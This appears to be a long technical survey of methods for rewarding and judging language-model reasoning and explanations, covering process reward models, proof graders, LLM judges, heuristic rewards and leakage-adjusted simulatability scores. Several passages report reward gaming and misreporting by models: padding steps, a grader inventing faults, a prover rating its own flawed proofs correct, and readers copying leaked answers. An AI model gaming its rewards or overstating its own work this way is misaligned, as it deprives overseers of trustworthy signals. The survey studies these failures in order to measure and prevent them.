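1. Sample more responses to each question than the update needs, and divide them into correct and incorrect ones.
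2. Give each response its mean step score, with a penalty if it has only one step or too many.
3. Keep the correct responses with the highest scores.
4. Keep about as many incorrect responses, either at random or by choosing those with the lowest scores.
5. Train on the kept responses with the outcome reward alone.

If the update keeps two responses from the earlier group of A, B, C and the wrong answer "12 × £2 = £24", and the PRM ranks A first, training uses A and the wrong answer, with advantages of 1 and −1. B and C, which had the same advantage as A under plain GRPO, have no effect on the update. The policy also cannot raise its reward by padding, although padding could still help a response pass the filter until the penalty for excess steps applies.

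The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Base model | Outcome reward only | Process score added | PROF, scores used for correct responses | PROF, scores used for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

PROF samples extra responses, but it still outperformed the other methods when Ye and colleagues compared them using equal compute. Adding the process score hurt performance most on LLaMA, probably because the PRM had learned from Qwen-style solutions. The version of PROF that filters both correct and incorrect responses also lost accuracy on LLaMA. Incorrect responses are harder to rank because many of their steps are correct.

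The filter is fairly weak at detecting correct answers reached by luck. Claude, used as a judge, labeled the reasoning as flawed in 26% of the 7-billion-parameter base model's correct responses. Discarding the lower-scoring half removed 66% of these flawed responses, whereas discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. About 18% of the remaining responses were still flawed.

### Recomputing the steps with a program

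*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that PRMs bring back the opacity and the openness to gaming that RLVR had removed from the outcome reward. It prefers checks that a program can carry out exactly. Zhang's self-training experiment, in which checking the steps raised GSM8K accuracy to 91.0%, did this for school mathematics. A solution entered the training data only if it passed four checks:

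- The final answer is correct.
- At least 80% of the sums that the program can read are right when an algebra library recomputes them.
- No named quantity changes value by more than half between distant steps without an update along the way.
- Counts are whole and not negative, and parts add up to their total where the program can detect this.

In the first round, the checks rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers. One rejected solution had 9 × 5 = 50 in its working and 45 as its final answer. Accuracy also improved on harder problems that were not in the training data, rising from 45.5% to 51.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 46.2% when Zhang filtered by the answer alone.

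The checks are too crude to show that all the rejected solutions were lucky guesses, as Zhang calls them. A solution with five calculations can pass with one of them wrong, and a solution with no readable calculations passes the arithmetic check automatically. In the pens example, B would pass because 12 − 4 is 8, and the program doesn't check whether a calculation is the right one for the problem. C would pass because it has no working to recompute.

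### The model's confidence in its own reasoning

A third source of step scores is the model that wrote the reasoning. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, ask it whether the reasoning is correct and use the probability it gives to "true". Their method, CORE-PO, multiplies this confidence in the reasoning by the model's confidence in the answer given the reasoning:

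C(r, a | x) = C(r | x) × C(a | x, r)

The model writes five responses to each question, and DPO trains it to prefer the ones with higher combined confidence. This requires no reference answers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 87.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and from 32.4% to 35.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. Training the model to prefer its most frequent answer gave 86.0% and 33.7%. Jang and colleagues expected the difference to be largest on multiple-choice questions, where bad reasoning often reaches the right option by chance.

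They also tried asking about each statement separately and averaging the results. This was better on three benchmarks and worse on GPQA, so the experiment gives only limited support for checking every step over judging the reasoning as a whole.

Training can reinforce confident mistakes, as it can when a model is rewarded for its most frequent answer. On ARC-Challenge, average confidence in the reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the share of reasoning that another model, o4-mini, judged correct rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%.

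Confidence can also be combined with a check of the answer. When Jang and colleagues trained on correct answers alone, the model reached 87.4% accuracy on ARC-Challenge, but o4-mini accepted only 73.6% of its reasoning, less than before training. The model had learned to discuss every option at length and made mistakes about the ones it rejected. Adding confidence in the reasoning to the training signal raised accuracy to 88.3% and the share of reasoning accepted to 81.9%.

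### Graders for whole proofs

A proof can fail because of a gap between steps that are each correct, so Shao and colleagues trained a grader to read the whole proof. It lists the faults it finds and then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs on the same scale, and the grader's reward in reinforcement learning was

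R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the grader's score and s is the mathematicians' score.

A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invents the faults it lists. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second grader, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark. The average mark for the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate.

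The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work in the same format. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality of the self-assessment is R_score, computed against the grader's score, times the second grader's mark. If the second grader gives full marks, the rewards are as follows:

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
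|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Labeling a flawed proof as flawed therefore earns a higher reward than labeling it correct, but fixing the proof earns the highest. Shao and colleagues added this term because their model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the separate grader easily found faults.

As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new training data. The researchers had the grader examine each new proof many times. A proof received the lowest score given in any of these reports if the second grading model confirmed enough of the reports that gave that score. If the second model confirmed no report of a fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to human experts or dropped them from the dataset. In the last two rounds, this procedure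 replaced human labelling entirely.

In November 2025, the resulting model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own grader. The model used a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem, assessing each one 64 times, and revising the best for up to 16 rounds.

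### Missing steps and unfaithful steps

Step checks can reject B if they test whether "so £8" follows from what came before. C is harder to reject, because "£8, because that is the price of 12 pens" contains no false step. Ling and colleagues distinguish errors inside a step from faults in how steps fit together, such as a missing necessary step. A checker that looks only for errors inside steps will pass C. ReCEval's information score might even favour C, for the same reason that a likelihood reward might. ROSCOE has a score for missing steps, but that score requires a human solution for comparison. Shao and colleagues' scale would penalise C for the gap.

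No check of the written steps can tell A from D, because both contain the same words. Ye and colleagues nevertheless describe PROF as making reasoning more faithful. Their evidence is that Claude found fewer flaws in the trained model's correct responses and that continuations from its steps succeeded more often. D would do as well as A on the first measure, and it would also match A on the second once the note was removed from the prompt.

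## Third view: a trained or prompted judge should rate the explanation as a whole

Many explanations, such as why a model recommended a novel or why an advertisement is persuasive, have no answer to check and no steps to verify. People can still tell a better explanation from a worse one, and they weigh several things together, such as whether it is accurate, fits the case and adds anything. On the third view, a judge should learn to do the same. A judge can also give partial credit, scoring a clumsy but sound explanation below an excellent one and above nonsense.

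Judges also cost less than human annotators. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates that three annotators cost $0.60 per rationale, while a judge built on GPT-6 Astra costs $0.017. That judge was stricter than people. It accepted 247 rationales, 238 of which a majority of human raters also accepted, but it rejected 33 others that the majority had accepted. Losing some good explanations is acceptable when the judge is used as a filter, but in reinforcement learning the same mistakes would push the model away from them.

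How closely judges agree with people varies by task. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), people and judges rated models' reasoning about future events from 1 to 5, and over 94% of the human ratings were within one point of the judge's. This is a loose test, since a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every rating from 2 to 4. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) reports close agreement on whether explanations of software failures gave causes and suggested action, but not on whether they were brief enough, which people also disagreed about. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), judges reached only fair agreement with a legal expert on court cases, and the sample of 30 documents was too small to make even that result reliable.

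### Early judges: acceptability filters and multiple rewards

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write five explanations for each question. Three crowdworkers marked each explanation as acceptable or not, and the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict these verdicts. The table shows how often all three crowdworkers accepted the explanation that each method picked from the five.

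| Method of choosing | Common-sense questions (%) | Sentence pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.6 | 14.7 |
| Explanation most probable under GPT-3 | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| Judge that sees only the explanation | 47.3 | 30.9 |
| Judge that also sees the question and answer | 59.9 | 38.7 |
| Best possible choice | 82.0 | 52.4 |

The trained judge beat GPT-3's own preferences. But a judge that wasn't given the question, and so couldn't tell whether the explanation answered it, achieved more than half of the full judge's improvement over random choice. The human ratings partly explain this, since acceptability correlated more with good grammar (0.31) than with support for the answer (0.22) or new information (0.05). Still, when the full judge chose a different explanation from GPT-3's default, its choice tended to contain more new information and support the answer better.

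Judges still serve as filters. In *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025) kept a teacher model's reasoning only if the answer was correct and a judge found no invented or spurious steps. Without this filtering, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell by about 4 points for one student model and 13 for the other. The experiment removed both checks together, so the judge's share of the gain is unknown.

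A single rating does not show what is wrong with an explanation. Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, therefore scored several properties separately. Their method, MaRio, used a model trained on common-sense statements to rate plausibility, and a second score for how much the rationale raised the probability of the correct answer. It also rewarded correct answers and penalised repetition:

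diversity = product, for n = 2, 3 and 4, of (different n-word runs ÷ all n-word runs)

"The snow leopard is a cat", written twice, contains 11 two-word runs, of which 6 are distinct. For three-word runs the share is 6 of 10, and for four-word runs it is 6 of 9. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.22. Ramnath and colleagues saw a small model produce this kind of repetition when they rewarded factual accuracy alone.

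MaRio sorts sampled rationales into bins for each property and marks each bin with a special token. The model learns which tokens go with which kind of rationale, and users then prompt it with the tokens for the best bins. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, MaRio reached 66.1% accuracy, and a model trained with a STaR-like filter on correct answers reached 65.9%. Although their accuracy was nearly equal, most annotators preferred only MaRio's rationale on 70% of the questions and only the other model's on 23%.

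With several rewards, developers also have to decide how to combine them. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a system that explains product recommendations, warns that in a sum of rewards the model may improve whichever part is easiest. When the system predicted what users would click on, reinforcement learning with summed rewards lowered its hit rate from 29.2% to 27.4%. Using the secondary rewards only as minimum requirements raised it to 32.6%. The reward for explanations follows the same pattern:

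reward = judge's score if diversity ≥ threshold, and 0 otherwise

The system's developers trained the judge to rank lists of explanations on qualities such as relevance, factuality and informativeness. Human annotators found that 40.7% of the new version's explanations met all seven of the developers' criteria, up from 36.0% for the previous version. The new version also used a new prompting method, so the reward may explain only part of the gain.

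### Training a judge to rank explanations

A judge that scores explanations one at a time may give them all nearly the same mark. Bailleux and colleagues argue that it should instead learn to put several explanations of the same answer in order. For each pair of sentences in e-SNLI, they assembled five explanations, which they called gold, good, fair, poor and nonsense. Each had a target score y between 0 and 1, and the judge gave it a score f. They compared several training losses, including these:

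regression loss = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

RankNet loss = −Σ log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ), over all pairs in which yᵢ > yⱼ

ListNet loss = −Σᵢ P_y(i) log P_f(i), where P_y(i) = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Regression compares each score with its own target, while RankNet, a pairwise loss, compares the scores of two explanations. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that the first explanation is better, and the loss falls as the better explanation's score rises relative to the other's. If the gold explanation gets 0.51 and the nonsense one 0.48, that pair adds 0.68 to the loss. With scores of 0.91 and 0.13, it adds 0.38. ListNet, a listwise loss, converts all five targets into shares that sum to 1, does the same with the judge's scores (P_f) and penalises the mismatch. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ListNet loss, so the judge learns only the gaps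 between the explanations' scores.

In one example from the paper, the task is to explain why "A man is playing guitar on stage" implies "A musician is performing". The last two columns of the table, which are not from the paper, show the advantages that the five explanations would receive if they formed a group in GRPO.

| Explanation | Regression score | ListNet score | Regression advantage | ListNet advantage |
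|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold: playing guitar on stage is a musical performance | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Good: the first sentence implies the second, as playing guitar is performing music | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Fair: the first sentence supports the second | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Poor: the sentences contradict each other | 0.49 | 0.32 | −0.69 | −0.72 |
| Nonsense: penguins and umbrellas | 0.48 | 0.13 | −1.54 | −1.41 |

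On 200 held-out questions, the researchers measured how often each judge ranked two explanations correctly, where chance is 50%. They also measured the spread of the judges' scores as a fraction of the spread of the targets, and how many PPO steps training on the scores took to converge.

| Training loss | Pairs in the right order | Relative spread | PPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 62% | 0.09 | Did not converge |
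| RankNet | 76% | 0.34 | 1,800 |
| ListNet | 87% | 0.92 | 1,000 |

The policy was GPT-2 medium, a small and old model. When trained on the regression judge's scores, it wrote explanations with an average quality of 2.9 out of 5 and an error rate of 34%. With the ListNet judge, the figures were 4.1 and 9%. With a judge trained on preferred and rejected explanations, they were 3.2 and 18% after 3,200 steps. Bailleux and colleagues report no new human raters, so it is unclear how far people would agree with these quality figures.

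### Narrow scores or wrong scores?

Bailleux and colleagues blame the narrow range of the regression scores, which is a problem for their version of PPO because that version only subtracts a baseline. The table of advantages shows that GRPO would remove most of the difference between the two judges in the guitar example.

A narrow range of scores also does more harm when training penalises drift from the original model, as theirs did with a weight of 0.1. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original model's odds of one explanation over another by exp(score difference ÷ 0.1). The factor for gold over nonsense is 1.35 with the regression scores and about 2,400 with ListNet's. Multiplying the regression scores by 26 would make the two factors equal.

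However, rescaling cannot correct the order of explanations, and the regression judge ranked 38% of pairs incorrectly. Rescaling would also magnify any noise. Such ranking errors would explain why the policy trained on the judge's scores did slightly worse than a model with no reinforcement learning, which scored 3.1 out of 5. A reward that was merely weak should have left quality roughly unchanged.

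Regression also does not require a narrow range of scores, since its loss is zero when every score equals its target. Giving every explanation the average score is best only for a judge that cannot tell them apart, and this one could to some extent. Its rank correlation with the targets was 0.51. If the linear correlation was about the same, squared error would be lowest when the scores had about half the spread of the targets, but they had less than a tenth. Stretching the scores would probably have reduced the judge's training loss, so the comparison may have been between ListNet and a poorly fitted regression model.

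### Templates for bad explanations

The larger doubt concerns the explanations themselves, because people wrote only the gold ones and the other four tiers come from templates. When the first sentence implies the second, the explanation in the "fair" tier is always "The premise supports the hypothesis." A judge can learn to recognise that sentence without assessing whether it explains anything. Judges with 7 billion parameters ranked the tiers perfectly, and one with 125 million came close. Bailleux and colleagues conclude that good data matters more than a large model, but the results would look the same if the judges identified each tier by its style.

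They made the task harder by drawing target scores from overlapping ranges, such as 0.70 to 1.00 for gold and 0.50 to 0.85 for good. This makes the targets less predictable, but the texts remain just as easy to tell apart. The program then adjusts each target for surface features, adding 0.05 if the explanation names the label and 0.03 for words such as "because". It subtracts 0.10 if a gold or good explanation has fewer than 15 words, which applies to the ten-word gold explanation about the guitar.

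Real mistakes are often harder to spot than the template errors about penguins and umbrellas. A stricter test would pair sound explanations with fluent, relevant but wrong ones written in the same style. The ranking losses may well pass that test, but their success with templates is weak evidence that they would.

### Checking the judge's reasons

A judge may also prefer the right explanation for a bad reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using judges that compare two responses to a request and list reasons before giving a verdict. They split human experts' reasons for the same verdicts into separate points and had another model match these points with the judge's reasons, using each reason at most once. Their score, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge also made.

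In one comparison, the request was for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Experts preferred response B, partly because response A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B as well. o3 made three of the experts' four points, while o3-mini made none and praised B's emojis and its label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length. The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the human points.

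Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

reward = (average precision of the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the experts made four points, and a judge matches three of them with its first, third and fourth reasons. The share of reasons that match is 1 after the first reason, 2/3 after the third and 3/4 after the fourth. Adding these shares and dividing by the experts' four points gives an average precision of 0.60. If the matches came third, fourth and fifth, it would be 0.36. The reward also has to include the verdict, because a judge trained on reasons alone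 gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 37%. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, was 82.0%, against 75.7% for a judge trained on verdicts alone. A model trained on the first judge's verdicts scored 69.1% on creative writing tasks, compared with 62.0% for one trained on the second judge's. But on a separate set of creative writing comparisons, the judge's rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%, so its reasons improved little on new material. The method also needs human reasons for every training example, and a match with them does not prove that the judge's stated reasons led to its verdict.

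*Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026) describes another way to reward a judge's explanations. One model writes an explanation, a second uses it to rate a response, and the reward reflects how much the explanation helped the second model match human ratings. A wrong explanation would still earn a reward if it happened to bring the second model's rating closer to the human one.

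### The question put to the judge

A judge's verdict depends on the question in its prompt. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied explanations of decisions such as refusals of public housing. One family had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. A model's explanation mentioned only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets in response would be refused again because of the home. When judges were asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they passed nearly every explanation, including those with this fault. A strong judge could identify the useful explanations when it was asked whether acting on them would change the decision.

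The same is likely to hold for the pens. A good judge should rate A highly whatever the prompt. A judge prompted only to check whether the statements are true may pass B, since 12 − 4 is 8, and C, since it contains nothing false. A capable model prompted to check whether the explanation gives a reason that supports £8 should reject both. A judge trained on acceptability ratings might be lenient with C, because those ratings depended so little on new information. Bailleux and colleagues' judge might place C in the middle, since their "fair" template also states a conclusion without giving a reason. B's score from that judge is hard to predict, because none of the tiers resembles a true but irrelevant calculation.

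D again gets the same rating as A. Even if the judge saw the note in the prompt, it could only flag the model's possible reliance on the note, not confirm it. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 could explain answers it would not have chosen about as well as those it would have chosen. A judge that rates acceptability would therefore pass many explanations of choices the model did not make.

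### Rewards that count words

Some developers replace the judge with features that a short program can count. Tiwari and Chauhan (2026), in *Shielded RecRL*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters to explain book recommendations, using this reward:

reward = 0.5 × min(words ÷ 40, 1) + 0.3 × (share of relevant keywords used) + 0.2 × (complete, punctuated sentences)

The keywords come from the book's description and the user's reading history. This kind of reward can detect whether an explanation is very short or ignores the user's tastes, but not whether the book matches the description. In a manual check, 8% of the explanations contained invented details. Forty words of grammatical sentences that included every keyword would earn full marks even if the sentences made no sense together.

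Average reward rose from 0.43 to 0.62. Simulated click-through was 22.5% higher with the trained model's explanations than with no explanation, and 15.6% higher with the untrained model's. The program that simulated the clicks added a bonus for explanations that suited the user's preferences, so the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about what readers like.

Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, used an even simpler reward:

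reward = min(words ÷ 50, 1) + (different words ÷ all words) + 0.3 for sentence punctuation − 0.3 if under five words

Training lengthened the average response from 34 to 63 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences. The researchers found the new answers better organised on five sample questions and saw no obvious loss of accuracy, but they point out that the reward doesn't measure medical correctness. The reward gives the same score to "Chest pain after exercise needs urgent care" and "Chest pain after exercise needs no care".

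Applied to the pens, this formula ranks the empty explanation first:

| Explanation | Length | Variety | Punctuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.44 |
| C | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.48 |

A loses to C because it uses the number 4 twice. The wrong answer, "12 × £2 = £24", would get 1.40 if it ended with a full stop.

Length and repetition are easier to defend as limits on a judge's score than as the whole score. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) uses them this way to train a model that detects AI-written text and explains its findings. A judge rates how credible the evidence is, and the reward for the explanation is that rating multiplied by a factor for length and repetition. The method also calculates separate advantages for the classification and the explanation, so training can make a correct classification more likely while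 making the poor explanation that came with it less likely.

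## Fourth view: an explanation is good if it helps a reader or a learner reach the answer

People usually explain something so that someone else will understand it. On the fourth view, a score should therefore measure what a reader gains from an explanation. The simplest version compares a reader's answers with and without it:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

When the reader is a language model, a program can compute this score for thousands of explanations, and nobody has to write reference explanations. The score subtracts the reader's unaided performance because readers can answer many questions without help, and an explanation deserves no credit for those. Depending on the score, the reader tries to give either the correct answer or the answer that the model gave, right or wrong. Researchers call a reader with the second task a simulator.

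Suppose a reader who has not learned about proportions cannot price 12 pens. After reading A, the reader answers £8. After reading C, "£8, because that is the price of 12 pens", the reader copies the same answer, so A and C produce the same gain. C gives away the answer without giving a reason for it, which is called leakage. Most of the work on this view has tried to keep leakage from raising the score.

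### Adjusting the gain for leakage

Discarding every explanation that reveals the answer would leave very little. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human explanations reveal it about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% of the time in e-SNLI. They did not regard this as a fault in itself. Their score, LAS, keeps the revealing explanations but limits their weight:

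1. Train a simulator to predict the model's answers. Hide the question or the explanation at random during training, so that the simulator can work from either one alone.
2. Put an explanation in the leaking group if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone, and in the non-leaking group otherwise.
3. Compute the gain within each group.
4. Take the plain average of the two gains, whatever the sizes of the groups.

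In the following case, 80 of 100 explanations leak.

| Group | Explanations | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 90 | 0.20 |

The raw gain is 0.20, but LAS is (0.25 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.125. The adjustment cuts the weight of the leaking group from 80% to 50%. Within that group, an explanation like C still gets as much credit as one like A.

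Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, doubt that averaging solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. If all but one leak, that one explanation determines half the score. Suppose 99 leaking explanations produce no gain and the hundredth, which doesn't leak, turns a wrong prediction into a right one. The raw gain is 0.01, but LAS is 0.5. e-SNLI is close to this case, since about 3% of its human explanations carry half the weight.

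LAS did detect a failure that raw accuracy misses. Hase and colleagues tested a model that wrote explanations without seeing its own answer. With these explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of the model's answers on e-SNLI, but LAS was −15.8 percentage points because the non-leaking explanations misled the simulator. Human explanations scored 4.3 points on e-SNLI and 14.7 on CoS-E. The best model, which wrote an explanation for each possible answer before choosing one, scored 6.7 on e-SNLI and 10.3 on CoS-E. BLEU did not correlate with LAS.

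Three of the researchers checked the simulator, a small T5 model, by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. They agreed with it about leakage in 78% of cases, but agreed less about whether an explanation had helped (rank correlation 0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations had little relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation gave the answer away, so a judge trained on such ratings may learn to reward leakage. Leakage remains a concern with newer simulators, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) recommends including a label-leakage baseline in any comparison.

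### Training on the adjusted score

Hase and colleagues also tried to train models to write explanations with a higher LAS. The score itself depends on counts of right and wrong predictions, so they used the simulator's probabilities instead:

reward = α × p(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × p(answer | explanation)

The second term penalises leakage. With α at 0.5, an explanation that gives the simulator a probability of 0.9 with the question and 0.3 without it earns 0.30. C would earn about 0, because "£8" is equally easy to copy in both conditions, and so would A. "Count the groups of three and multiply by the price of a group" would earn more, because it lets the simulator reach the answer only when the question is present. So the penalty favours explanations that leave the last step to the reader.

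The researchers trained two models on each dataset, once by passing an approximate gradient through the simulator and once by reinforcement learning. The table gives LAS in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Before | Approximate gradient | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains without seeing its answer, e-SNLI | −15.8 | −10.1 | −10.8 |
| Explains after seeing its answer, e-SNLI | 4.3 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
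| Explains without seeing its answer, CoS-E | −7.1 | −6.3 | −5.0 |
| Explains after seeing its answer, CoS-E | −1.3 | 3.1 | −9.2 |

Only the first of the four changes from the gradient method was statistically significant, and the resulting model's explanations still did more harm than good. However, leakage fell from 85.6% to 75.2% in the last row. Reinforcement learning was unstable. The simulator also learned alongside the model, and Hase and colleagues note that two models trained together may gradually come to use words in ways that people do not.

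### Counting only new information: REV

LAS gives a high score to a sentence that merely joins the question to its answer, as Chen and colleagues found when they tested such sentences. Their own score, REV, uses that sentence as the zero point. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", the sentence b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." REV measures how much the rationale r adds to b:

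REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

Here y is the answer, and the evaluators g and g′ are both fine-tuned to produce it from the text they receive. If g′ gives the answer a probability of 0.5 from b alone and g gives it 0.9 from b and the rationale together, REV is 0.59. A rationale that only repeats b scores about zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

REV ranked four sources of explanations for 230 common-sense questions in the same order as human raters did. Human explanations came first, followed by those from a model given the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. LAS reversed the last two. On 250 explanations by GPT-3, REV matched human judgments of whether the explanation supported the answer 80% of the time. LAS was zero for 56% of these explanations because it counts only changes from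 a wrong prediction to a right one or the reverse.

REV does not measure whether the rationale is true or the answer correct. GPT-3 answered 77% of common-sense questions correctly and LaMDA, another large model, answered 59% correctly, but LaMDA had the higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. Both models wrote reasons that supported the answers they then gave, whether or not those answers were correct.

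### Neutralising the words that leak: RORA

REV also depends on b leaving some doubt about the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out that b can leak the answer too. On a yes-or-no question, a sentence that joins question and answer practically reveals the answer, so a good rationale has nothing left to add. This may partly explain why human explanations average only 0.08 on REV for e-SNLI, which has three fixed labels, compared with 0.79 for a set of common-sense questions with varied answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to the explanations themselves, many of which follow a template.

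RORA goes back to the plain question as its baseline and tries to make the evaluator ignore leaking words:

1. A small model learns to guess the answer from the explanations alone. A program measures how much each word contributes to these guesses across the dataset and flags the words that contribute most. The model is deliberately too weak to follow an argument, so it relies on words that give the answer away.
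2. A second model rewrites the flagged words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" acquires a twin, "The answer is False", while the question and its correct answer stay the same.
3. An evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty if its way of predicting is not equally suited to each. The rewritten words now point in every direction, so the evaluator has to use the rest of the explanation.

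The score is then

RORA = log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)

where the evaluator from step 3 supplies the first probability, and a model that sees only the question x supplies the second.

Jiang and colleagues compared the scores on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and its human explanation lists facts about people and horses. The scores have different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

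| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, written by people | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| The same facts, then a statement of the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | Undefined |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| A statement of the answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | Undefined |

A good score should be about equal for the first two rows and much lower for the others. RORA follows this pattern, and a version with a larger evaluator separates the two groups more clearly, scoring the first two rows 0.381 and 0.348 and the others 0.026 and 0.024. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer.

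RORA's scores also matched human ratings more closely than REV's did. Across explanations by four models for 229 StrategyQA questions, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. People rated GPT-4's explanations highest and those of Flan-T5, a much weaker model, lowest. RORA's scores gave the same order, while REV's put Flan-T5 first. REV's good results on common-sense questions therefore seem to depend on those questions having many possible answers. Even 0.36 is a modest correlation for a score that might be used to decide which explanations to keep.

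RORA would also be awkward to use as a reward. Its list of leaking words comes from a fixed set of explanations, and a model in training could find new ways to give the answer away. Developers would probably have to repeat all three steps as the model's wording changed.

### Leakage in long chains of thought

Current reasoning models write long chains of thought, and the answer often appears well before the end. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, cut such chains into ten parts and gave growing portions to four weaker models. On their own, the weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. With the whole chain, their accuracy was on average within 0.2 points of the accuracy of the model that wrote it.

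Most of that can be copying. When the readers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the chain stated the answer, but when they could continue the reasoning themselves, 88.1% came before that point. Some of these would be problems that the reader could have solved unaided. Whether a chain seems to help readers reason or only gives them an answer to copy can therefore depend on whether they are allowed to continue the reasoning.

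In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had weak readers continue from portions of a model's chain of thought. They collected 84,396 chains from 12 models and scored each model by the readers' average accuracy over all portions of its chains. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 on the tasks themselves but ranked eleventh on this score. More accurate models tended to help weak readers less (correlation −0.39), although Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first on the score. Leaked answers do not explain the ranking, because when the researchers left out every portion that already contained the answer, the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the old one.

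A chain that opened with the answer would score very well on this average, so Roytburg and colleagues added a second measure, based on how evenly the readers' first correct answers are spread along the chain. Models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other (a correlation of −0.51).

### Hiding the explanation at test time

Another remedy is to take the explanation away before the test. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to studying an admissions committee's past decisions in order to predict its next ones. A letter saying that the committee received too many applications reveals the decision but doesn't help predict the decision on the next applicant, whereas a letter that gives the committee's reasons might.

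In their method, one student model learns from a teacher's answers alone, and another learns from the same answers with explanations. Both then predict the teacher's answers to new questions without any explanations. The score is the difference in accuracy. The explanations in these experiments were highlighted words, and one way to use them was to train the student to attend more to those words.

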